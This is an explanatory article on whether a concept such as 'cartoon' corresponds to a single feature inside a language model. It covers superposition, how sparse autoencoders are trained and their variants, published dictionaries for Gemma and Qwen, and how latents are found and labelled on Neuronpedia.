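# Whether a concept such as "cartoon" has a single feature inside a language model

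## What it means for a concept to have a single feature

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its designers write the training procedure but not the model's internal workings, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out by examining the numbers the model computes between input and output. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that re-describes those numbers in terms of many thousands of units. Researchers can often give a unit a short label, such as "mentions of cartoons". The label suggests that the model has one place for cartoons and that someone has found it. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "one place" means.

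### From a word to a direction

A language model first cuts a sentence such as "The newspaper printed a cartoon of the mayor" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. A common word is often a single token, while rarer words are split into pieces. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "photoperiodism", where someone who sees only the fragment "photo" cannot tell which word it belongs to. "Cartoonish" may raise the same difficulty.

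For each token the model computes a long list of numbers, and it updates the list at every one of its layers. The list at one layer for one token is an activation. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention part of each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's activation separately. The model adds their outputs to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. By a middle layer, the activation at "cartoon" can reflect the earlier word "newspaper" but not the later word "mayor". The activation at "mayor" can also carry information about cartoons. Asking where a model represents "cartoon" therefore requires specifying a layer and a token.

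A neuron is one of the built-in units inside an MLP, and it produces a single number. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers of an activation, such as "somewhat more of the first, much less of the second", and so on. To measure how strongly an activation contains a direction, one multiplies each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the direction and adds up the products. A neuron is a special case of a direction, with all the weight on one number.

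### What "cartoon" covers

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. They give the example of "bank", which names two unrelated concepts, a river bank and a financial institution. The senses of "cartoon" are harder to separate because they are related. "Cartoon" can refer to the written word itself, a drawing style with heavy outlines and exaggerated proportions, or an animated film or series. It can also mean a single newspaper drawing with a political point, and behaviour can be "cartoonish" without any drawing. Art historians also use the word for a full-size preparatory drawing.

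A model could have a unit for any one of these, for all of them together, or for some grouping that English has no word for. Barez and colleagues stress this last possibility, since a network's concepts need not match categories that people can name. Well-chosen sentences can separate these possibilities. "He ran off the cliff and hung in the air before he fell" describes cartoon behaviour without using the word. "The gallery owns a cartoon by Leonardo" uses the word but has nothing to do with the cartoon style. A unit that fires on the Leonardo sentence and not on the cliff sentence is probably tracking a string of letters. Ten sentences that all use "cartoon" in its ordinary sense cannot show this, because the word and the subject appear together in every one.

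### Why researchers moved away from neurons

The single neuron was the natural place to look for a unit that represents "cartoon". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the individual nerve cell as the functional unit of the brain. The approach had some success in image models, where researchers found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an older image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts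 of cars.

A neuron that fired for both cartoons and tax law would be a poor indicator of either, and raising its activation to produce cartoons would also produce some tax law. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads, the separate sub-units of an attention layer, have the same problem. However, Barez and colleagues cite recent work that finds MLP neurons easier to interpret than is usually thought.

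The residual stream gives another reason not to examine the numbers one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) makes the argument for word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model assigns to words at the start. If an invertible linear transformation is applied to the embeddings and undone in the next weights, the model behaves exactly as before, although each number now means something different. So nothing in the architecture favors lining up a concept with any particular number. This argument fails inside an MLP, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role.

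### Directions, and more of them than there is room for

If concepts do not line up with neurons, they may still line up with directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form it holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction that stands for one property and each a is a strength that depends on the text. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". A weaker form holds only that some concepts work this way. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form: simple linear detectors succeed on many concepts, and adding a direction to an activation often shifts a model's output as one would expect. They also list counterexamples, such as features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces,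 and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings and not a law.

Under the hypothesis, a single feature for "cartoon" would be a direction in the model's activations. The strength of the activation along that direction would track how much the text concerns cartoons, and adding the direction to the activation would move the output towards cartoons.

A list of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model that handles all kinds of text can use many more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store the extra properties by letting directions overlap slightly. Others had proposed similar ideas, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown superposition in a neural network, and they set out to show it in one small enough to inspect completely.

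*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks on invented features with random values, varying how often each feature was zero. Each network had to compress these values into a shorter list and then recover them. Compression was linear, h = Wx. Recovery used the same weights in reverse, a bias, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training reduced the squared error, with more important features counting for more. One network had five features and only two numbers to store them in. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon.

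When the directions for different features overlap, a reading taken along one direction picks up a little of its neighbours, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features, say "cartoon" and "tax law", share one number. Cartoon is stored as +1 and tax law as −1, and any positive value is read as cartoon and any negative value as tax law. This method fails only when both features are present, as in an article on the taxation of animation studios, because the two values cancel and neither feature is detected. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, the method recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 1%. The best purely linear method recovers at most half, however rare the features are. A poor score from a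 linear probe for "cartoon", which is a direction fitted on labelled examples, therefore does not show that the model lacks the concept.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise, and four years later Barez and colleagues still classed superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In a geometric example from Shi and colleagues, two features start on separate neurons, and their directions are then rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

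Bricken and colleagues also argue that training can favor a neuron that responds to more than one context, even where superposition is impossible. In their example, four contexts never occur together, each has its own correct next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the neuron that fires for two.

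Still, superposition is the main reason researchers look for directions rather than neurons, and use sparse autoencoders to find them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that if only a few features are active on any one token, it may be possible to recover them by searching for a large set of directions from which each activation can be rebuilt using only a few. This set is the autoencoder's dictionary, and each unit in it is a latent, which is a candidate for a feature of the model. Neither hypothesis implies that a concept with an English name has exactly one direction, or that a latent labeled with that name captures the whole concept.

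### Five claims inside "there is a cartoon feature"

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. A researcher can take the model apart and ask what each part does, or start from a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. Browsing a dictionary is an example of the first approach, and it can establish that a given latent responds to cartoons. A researcher who asks where the model represents cartoons is taking the second approach, and has to consider every other part of the model that might be involved. Someone who reports a cartoon feature could be making any of the following claims.

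| Property | What it asserts of a "cartoon" latent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | When the latent is active, the text concerns cartoons | Collect the tokens on which it fires and count how many belong to the concept |
| Coverage | When the text concerns cartoons, the latent is active | Collect varied cartoon texts and count how many set it off |
| Sufficiency | Raising the latent brings cartoons into the output | Set it high on an unrelated prompt and read what the model writes |
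| Necessity | Removing the latent takes cartoons away | Set it to zero on cartoon texts and measure what the model can no longer do |
| Stability | Another dictionary for the same model contains the same latent | Train a second dictionary and look for a match |

Bricken and colleagues used a similar checklist in 2023, on latents from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They asked whether each latent was specific, sensitive and causally effective, whether it differed from every individual neuron, and whether it had a counterpart in a second model. Their best-documented case is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. The latent was less sensitive than it was specific, because it did not fire on some Arabic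 text. In the examples they inspected, it failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, five times, and a different Arabic latent fired each time.

The base rate matters for "cartoon" too. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns cartoons, and a latent fires on all of these and on one in 1,000 of the rest. Only about one firing in eleven would have anything to do with cartoons, even though the latent rarely fires on unrelated tokens.

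A script is also an unusually easy concept to score, because a fixed set of characters defines it. Bricken and colleagues say they picked their cases for this reason, and that text about fantasy games would be much harder to define. "Cartoon" is hard to define in the same way, much more so than Arabic. To compute its selectivity or coverage, researchers must first decide whether the Leonardo drawing counts.

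The causal tests can be read loosely or strictly. When Bricken and colleagues forced the Arabic latent to its maximum after a plain run of numbers, the model's continuation changed in line with the label. This shows sufficiency in the loose sense, which is the sense used in the table. Barez and colleagues define a much stricter sufficiency score, which measures how much of the original behaviour survives after replacing everything outside the chosen unit with reference values. A lone cartoon latent would almost certainly score near zero, since a model needs most of its other parts to produce an English sentence at all. Even the loose test leaves open whether a latent makes the model describe a cartoon or only repeat the word "cartoon".

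Barez and colleagues measure necessity by the share of performance lost when one switches the unit off, and they advise comparing that loss with the loss from switching off random units of the same size. Removing the Arabic latent made the model's predictions of Arabic text worse, but several other latents are active on the same script, and the drop was far from a total loss of performance. Redundancy makes this test hard to pass. If two latents each carry the whole concept, removing either one alone leaves the model able to use the other, so both fail even if they do well on every other test.

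Stability here means that two dictionaries for the same model agree. If a latent comes and goes with the autoencoder's random seed, it is hard to regard as the model's own unit. Whether different models learn the same feature is a separate question. Bricken and colleagues found a close match for their Arabic latent, with a correlation of 0.91, in a second transformer that differed only in its random starting point, which suggests that models of that kind tend to learn the feature.

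### Localisation

Localisation is the strong claim that all five properties hold for one unit at a stated layer. The layer must be stated because the residual stream carries information forward, so a concept can be readable at many layers, through different units at each.

Most published claims about features are weaker than this, often deliberately. Shi and colleagues grade claims on six levels. The lowest requires only that some decoder can extract a property from the activation with better than baseline accuracy. Higher levels require that researchers have recovered the actual direction, that intervening on it changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and finally that the account predicts results it was not fitted to. They warn that evidence for one level cannot replace evidence for another, because the levels do not imply one another. Barez and colleagues make a related point about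 refusal, a model's tendency to decline a request. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but this does not show that the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Other structures that matter just as much may remain undiscovered.

The same latent can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a latent in a middle layer fires on the token "cartoon" and nowhere else. A researcher who browses its top examples will correctly label it "mentions of cartoons". Its selectivity is close to perfect, apart from occasional uses of "cartoon" to mean a Renaissance preparatory drawing. But its coverage is poor, because it does not fire on "animated short" or on a page about Bugs Bunny that never uses the word "cartoon". Setting the latent high makes the model repeat "cartoon" without describing any cartoons. When the latent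 is set to zero, the model still completes "Bugs Bunny is a famous" with "cartoon character", because the name provides enough information for the prediction through other units. A larger dictionary for the same layer has no such latent, only one for newspaper drawings and another for animated television.

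## How a sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features

Whether a sparse autoencoder has a latent for "cartoon" depends on both the language model and how researchers train the autoencoder. They collect activations from one place in the model. The autoencoder encodes each activation as a much longer list of values, one per latent, and decodes that list back into an activation. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights so that the decoded activation is close to the original and most of the values are zero.

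### From an activation to latents and back

Researchers collect activations by running the language model over a large body of text and saving the numbers it computes at one layer. They can take these from the residual stream, the MLP or the attention output. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained separate autoencoders at all three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. The autoencoder receives one activation at a time, without the surrounding text. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them so that each training batch mixed unrelated texts.

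The encoder turns an activation x into a list f with one number per latent:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

The encoder first subtracts c, an offset close to a typical activation. Each row of the matrix E is one latent's direction, and multiplying by E gives each latent a score for how strongly the activation contains its direction. The bias b shifts each score up or down. ReLU then sets negative scores to zero, so a negative bias works as a threshold.

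The decoder rebuilds the activation from the list:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results and adds the offset back. This is the weighted sum described by the linear representation hypothesis, with the latents' values as the strengths.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a set of dictionaries that Alibaba's Qwen Team released for its own models. An activation in the residual stream of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and each dictionary for it has about 65,000 latents. At most 50 of these are active on any token in one version, and at most 100 in the other. The team trained both versions for each of the model's 36 layers, so someone looking for "cartoon" in this one model has 72 dictionaries to search.

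Each latent also has two directions, a row of E that detects something and a column of D that helps rebuild the activation. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ. They found that when several latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions pointed further apart, which kept the latents from activating one another. Neel Nanda, who repeated the study on a different one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's two directions, an angle of 60 degrees. So even a single latent that reliably tracks cartoons does not supply one "cartoon direction", because the direction that best detects cartoons may be quite far from the one that adds them to the activation.

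### What training minimises

In the original version of the method, training reduces the average of this loss over all the collected activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by λ, which sets the penalty's weight relative to reconstruction error. Researchers fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the latents' values tiny and the decoder directions very long.

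The L1 penalty is mainly what makes the latents easier to interpret than the numbers in the activation. Without it, an autoencoder with twice as many latents as the activation has numbers could copy every activation perfectly, using one latent for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part. Those latents would be no easier to interpret than the numbers themselves. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of λ, the weight on the penalty, as a compromise, because a high value loses information about the activation and a low value leaves so many latents active that they become harder to interpret.

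This loss does not refer to any concept, word or label, and researchers label the latents after training. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a common approach, which is to collect the texts on which a latent fires and ask a language model what they have in common. Researchers hope that the directions that allow a sparse reconstruction are also the ones the model uses, but the two can differ.

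Suppose a model has one direction for cartoons and a perpendicular one for children, and the two always occur together in the training text, each at strength 1. Two separate latents would reconstruct these activations perfectly, with an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions would also reconstruct them perfectly, but its value would be about 1.4, so the penalty would be only about 1.4λ. Training would therefore favour one "children's cartoons" latent, even if later layers used the two directions separately. McDougall and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders form such spurious combinations in toy models, and they list whether this also happens in real models as an open problem.

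In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between latents and concepts using a concept with an exact definition, the first letter of a token. They used 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. For example, the latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the best description of such latents was roughly "this letter near the start". A dictionary may well contain a latent that is similarly close to "cartoon" but none that matches it exactly.

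The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the text researchers train it on. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a latent lowers it more if its direction is common and strong in the training data. Hussein and colleagues mapped 16,384 latents of a dictionary for Gemma 2 and found that many of them concerned programming, which they attribute to the amount of code in the dictionary's training data.

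### Interference in a small example

The simplest case of overlapping directions that is still worth working through has three concepts and only two numbers to store them in. Let the concepts be cartoons, tax law and cookery, and give them directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

cartoons = (1, 0)
tax law = (−0.5, 0.87)
cookery = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the autoencoder has found these three directions exactly, its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder, and it has no biases. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

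A text about cartoons alone, at strength 2, has the activation (2, 0). The three scores are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero and leaves the cartoon score at 2, from which the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly.

An article on the taxation of animation studios might have cartoons and tax law both at strength 1. Its activation is the sum of the two directions, (0.5, 0.87). The score for cartoons is 1 from its own direction minus 0.5 from tax law, or 0.5. Tax law also scores 0.5, and cookery scores −1, which becomes 0. Both concepts in the article therefore appear at half their real strength. The reconstruction is half the original activation, and the squared length of the error is a quarter of the original activation's.

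The error is worse when the concepts have unequal strengths. With cartoons at 2 and tax law at 1, the readings are 1.5 and 0, so the tax law latent is inactive on a text about tax law. Someone who checked only that latent would conclude that the concept was absent.

Different encoder weights would not solve the problem for every mixture. To measure cartoons correctly when they are mixed with either tax law or cookery, the cartoon latent's weights would have to score its own direction at 1 and the other two at 0. This is impossible because the three directions add up to zero, so their scores must too. Weights that scored tax law at 0 would give the correct value for cartoons in the two mixtures above, but they would score cookery at −1, so the cartoon latent would be 0 for a text that combined cartoons and cookery equally. A method that searched through combinations of latents would find the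 correct answer for cartoons and tax law, since setting both latents to 1 rebuilds the activation exactly. The encoder doesn't search, because it only multiplies the activation by its weights once and sets negative values to zero.

Bricken and colleagues tried several dictionary-learning methods that search for the combination of features in each activation. They preferred the autoencoder because it can handle billions of activations and because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. A model's MLP layers have much the same structure as the encoder, so they are probably subject to similar interference. In a real model, with thousands of numbers per activation, most pairs of directions can be much closer to perpendicular than a pair 120 degrees apart, so each overlap does less harm, but many more overlaps are present at once.

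### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

A negative bias, or a higher threshold, can stop a latent from firing on small amounts of interference. The L1 penalty does this too, but it also lowers the values of latents that should be active. For example, if a single latent's direction is present at strength 2 and λ = 0.4, the loss (2 − f)² + 0.4f is lowest when f is 1.8, so a perfectly trained autoencoder would give the latent a value of 1.8. Every active value is λ/2 too low, and anything weaker than λ/2 becomes zero. The later variants separately determine which latents are active and how strong they are.

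TopK keeps the k highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so the loss can be reconstruction error alone. However, it allows the same number of latents for every token, whether the token is "cartoon" in an art review or "the" in a simple sentence. BatchTopK removes this restriction by keeping the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so k is only the average number kept per token. JumpReLU instead gives each latent its own learned threshold. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero.

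The table applies the four rules to invented scores for four latents: 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 on the token "cartoon", and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 on the token "the".

| Rule | Values kept on "cartoon" | Values kept on "the" |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 on average | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.6 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 0.7 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 | none |

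Under TopK, a latent can have a clearly positive score and still count as inactive because other latents scored higher. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a latent for words with an "s" near the start. On most of the tokens it missed, its score was positive but too low to be kept. A researcher who finds a "cartoon" latent inactive on a cartoon text should therefore check its score before concluding that the direction is absent.

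JumpReLU dictionaries usually replace the L1 cost with a cost on the number of active latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero values in f)

The penalty is then the same for a strong latent as for a weak one, which removes the pressure to shrink values. But a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. The method instead uses an approximate signal based on scores close to the threshold. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) reported that JumpReLU gave the best reconstruction at a given number of active latents on Gemma 2 9B. McDougall and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, later called the improvement slight. They valued JumpReLU partly because it let them aim for a chosen number of active latents and penalize latents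 that fire very often. With that penalty, they could eliminate all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

### How the settings make a latent broad or narrow

The density of an average latent, meaning how often it fires, is the average number of active latents per token divided by the size of the dictionary. The user chooses both numbers. The dictionaries for Gemma 3 range from about 16,000 latents to about a million, with targets from 10 to 150 active latents per token. The average latent therefore fires on anywhere from about one token in 110 (150 active out of 16,000) to one in 100,000 (10 active out of a million).

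If one token in 10,000 concerns cartoons, the average latent in the first dictionary fires about 90 times as often as the concept occurs, and the average latent in the second fires about a tenth as often. Firing rates vary widely within each dictionary, so either could still contain a latent that fires exactly as often as cartoons come up. But a latent for cartoons alone would be unusually narrow in the first dictionary, while the second has room for several latents that each cover part of the subject.

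Bricken and colleagues saw latents narrow in this way as they enlarged the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one fired on "the" in mathematical writing generally. When the dictionary had 16,384, one fired on "the" in writing about machine learning and made words such as "dataset" and "classifier" more likely to follow.

Allowing fewer latents to be active at once can also produce narrow latents. A dictionary with one latent for "the" and another for physics uses both to describe "the" in a physics text, whereas a single latent for "the in physics" is enough on its own. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their L1 penalty might favour such combinations too strongly, although they thought that the model itself probably represents some of them.

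When more latents are active, a concept may instead correspond to several broad latents that fire together. Zhang and colleagues trained dictionaries on embeddings of photographs and review sentences, then measured how many latents had to be active at once to identify an image class or a star rating most accurately. This number rose with the average number of active latents, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.82. At a similar number of active latents, larger ReLU dictionaries tended to need fewer latents per concept. Because the study used embeddings, the exact figures may not carry over to activations inside a language model that generates text.

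No dictionary rebuilds activations perfectly, and there are two common ways to measure what it misses. The fraction of variance unexplained is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. Delta loss is the increase in the language model's prediction error when researchers replace its activations with the reconstructions. The two measures can disagree. In Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues found similar unexplained fractions at all three sites in a layer, but delta loss was higher for the residual stream than for the MLP or attention outputs. No latent represents what the reconstruction leaves out, and larger dictionaries pick up features that smaller ones miss. Failing to find a "cartoon" latent is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

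A latent that never fires is called dead, and dead latents reduce the effective size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues checked for dead latents at four points during training and pointed each one towards an activation that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly. *Qwen-Scope* instead added a term to the loss, and almost all of its dictionaries had a negligible number of dead latents. Counting only dead latents can still overstate how much of the dictionary is useful. In some of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired on only about one token in ten million. They could interpret almost none of these and regarded them as an artefact of training.

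On *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google's download page for one of the Gemma 3 models, the developers recommend dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 latents for general use, with 30 to 60 active at a time. This practical advice does not identify the size at which latents match the model's own features, and McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure a dictionary's quality.

### The one-layer study of 2023

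In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of the method on language. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* had just applied it to somewhat larger models, but they chose a very small one so that they could examine it in depth. Their transformer had one layer, 512 neurons and a residual stream of only 128 numbers. They trained it on 100 billion tokens, far more than a model of that size would normally receive, in the hope that it would form cleaner features. Because the model has only one layer, each latent's effect on the predicted next token is close to linear and easy to calculate.

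Bricken and colleagues then trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the MLP, and focused on the one with 4,096. When they replaced the MLP's activations with this autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With the largest autoencoder and a weak L1 penalty, it kept 94.5%. Both percentages compare the model with a version whose MLP is switched off, which the researchers considered a poor baseline that makes the results look better than they are.

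The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on their effect on the model's output. A latent could therefore reflect a regularity in the text that the model does not use. Because the output played no part in training, checking how a latent affects it, as in the Arabic script example, is an independent test. For a few of their dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues followed ordinary training with a short phase that also penalised changes in the model's predictions, to favour latents that matter to the output. This makes the test less independent for those dictionaries.

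As a control, Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on the model after shuffling the numbers within each of its weight matrices, which destroyed whatever it had learned. Many of the latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Even so, when the language model Claude wrote a label for each latent and predicted from the label where it would fire, its predictions had a higher median score for the shuffled model's latents than for the trained model's. Latents that respond to a single token are very easy to predict. A latent that fires on the token "cartoon" and has an accurate label could thus come from a model that has learned nothing about cartoons.

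### Dictionaries for current models

Training a full set of dictionaries takes so much computing and storage that most researchers use published ones. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU dictionaries for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of a third. Its successor came out in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the basic and the chat versions. Building it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The new dictionaries also use JumpReLU, but their training adds a "Matryoshka" loss. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that this loss helps reduce feature absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general one's role.

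*Qwen-Scope* followed in 2026 with TopK dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Most of the dictionaries are for the base model, not the chat version. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, hosts both sets and many smaller ones. In October 2026 its list included dictionaries for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and BatchTopK dictionaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Another release, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, combines BatchTopK with the Matryoshka method for two Gemma 2 models and one Gemma 3 model. All of these models have public weights, so outsiders can run them.

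Nearly every one of these dictionaries describes a single layer, although a feature may be spread over several. McDougall and colleagues therefore also trained crosscoders, in which a latent detects something at one layer and helps rebuild the activations at that layer and later ones. They first tried starting a crosscoder from latents in the single-layer dictionaries, but many of these were redundant because the dictionaries for different layers contained latents for roughly the same concept. They had to develop a procedure that skipped a latent if an earlier layer had already supplied a similar one.

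## What published dictionaries hold for the word "cartoon"

Anyone can search Neuronpedia's more than 50 million latents and other directions for "cartoon", and the search returns quite a few latents. They differ in how often they fire and in which words they make the model more likely to produce. Some have little to do with cartoons despite their labels.

### Finding a candidate

The quickest method is to search the labels. The site ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the query, so a search for "cartoon" can also return "animated media". *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that also helps users choose a layer. It uses an embedding model to turn the query and each label into lists of 3,072 numbers, then compares them. It takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 labels closest to the query, counts how many come from each layer's dictionary, and averages each dictionary's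 rank over the three counts. A dictionary with one excellent match for "cartoon" can therefore rank below one with many moderate matches.

A label search also misses any latent with a poor label. Neuronpedia has a latent labelled "positive descriptions of media, particularly shows and games" in a dictionary for the last layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The word it promotes most is "Cartoon", which is not in the label. It also promotes "Cartesian" and "cart", so it may reflect spelling as much as subject.

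Researchers can bypass the labels by running text through the model. Given a passage, Neuronpedia returns the latents that fire most strongly on it, or on any single token. But the strongest latents for "The newspaper printed a cartoon of the mayor" will probably include some for newspapers and local politics. To remove these, one can run similar sentences without the concept and rank every latent by the difference:

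score = average value on cartoon sentences − average value on control sentences

Suppose three latents average 6, 4 and 2.5 on the cartoon sentences, and 0, 4 and 0.5 on the same sentences with "photograph" in place of "cartoon". Subtracting the second average from the first gives scores of 6, 0 and 2. This comparison eliminates the second latent, which tracks newspapers. If the control sentences had come from commercial contracts, on which none of the three fired, the newspaper latent would have scored 4 and ranked above the third, which tracks children's television.

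Someone still has to check each candidate latent on the ranking's shortlist by reading the passages where it fires most strongly and the tokens it promotes. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's output direction. The dot product of a latent's decoder direction with the same output direction therefore estimates how much one unit of the latent raises or lowers that token's score. This calculation leaves out the effects of later layers, so it is a rougher guide at layer 4 of a 26-layer model than near the end.

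A worked example from Li and colleagues shows why the passages matter. A user searched for "plant" and found a layer 4 latent in Gemma 2 2B labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The promoted words, such as "plants" and "planted", agreed with the label. The tool also plots how strongly the latent fires on each passage against how closely the passage matches the label. The latent fired strongly on one passage that matched the label poorly because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The latent apparently responds to the word and also carries its botanical meaning. A "cartoon" latent could likewise fire strongly on a passage that uses the word for a Leonardo drawing.

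### How a language model writes the labels

Dictionaries are far too large for people to label by hand. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that automatically labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with around $200,000 using earlier methods. The group found the automatic labels similar to human-written ones.

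Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* method gives the labelling model 24 tokens around the point where the latent peaks, the peak token itself and the ten words the latent promotes most. Its *np_max-act* method leaves out the promoted words. An older method, adapted from OpenAI's work on neurons, gives the model each token with the latent's value on it. In every case the labelling model has to guess a rule from a few examples, and *DECODE* (2026) warns that such models are prone to explanations that do not match what the latent does.

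Labels tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the labelling model will probably write "Tom", and an automatic check on the same data will give that label a perfect score. Similarly, a latent that fires on "cartoon" only in reviews of television programmes could get the label "mentions of cartoons".

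The same study estimated how common this is by using language models to turn some of the labels into text-matching rules, then comparing the rules with where the latents fired. About half matched almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, and it works much better for labels about particular words than for labels such as "animated media", which are hard to express as a matching rule.

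Short labels also fail to distinguish latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 latents from two models and found only 235 different labels, with "plural nouns" alone covering 101 latents. Experts wrote these labels by hand, so the problem is not specific to automatic labelling. Two latents labelled "cartoons" may behave quite differently.

Some labels are wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 cases in which a trained explainer's description of a latent scored badly against the existing automatic label. It attributed 43.5% of them to errors in the existing label and 27% to the explainer's mistakes. A further 18% involved latents that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, which leaves very few examples to learn from. Because the sample included only disagreements, 43.5% is not an error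 rate for labels in general.

Neuronpedia has a doubtful label of this kind for a latent at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. The label describes words related to "cart" and "cartoons" in a branding or product context, but the latent probably responds to the letters "cart" at the start of any word. The tokens it promotes most are "-ilage", "-wright" and "-esian", which complete "cartilage", "cartwright" and "Cartesian".

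*Steering LLMs?* (2026) avoids the guess by using datasets of labeled texts to assign latents to concepts. Each latent's label is then based on its measured response, but the method works only for concepts that someone has collected texts for.

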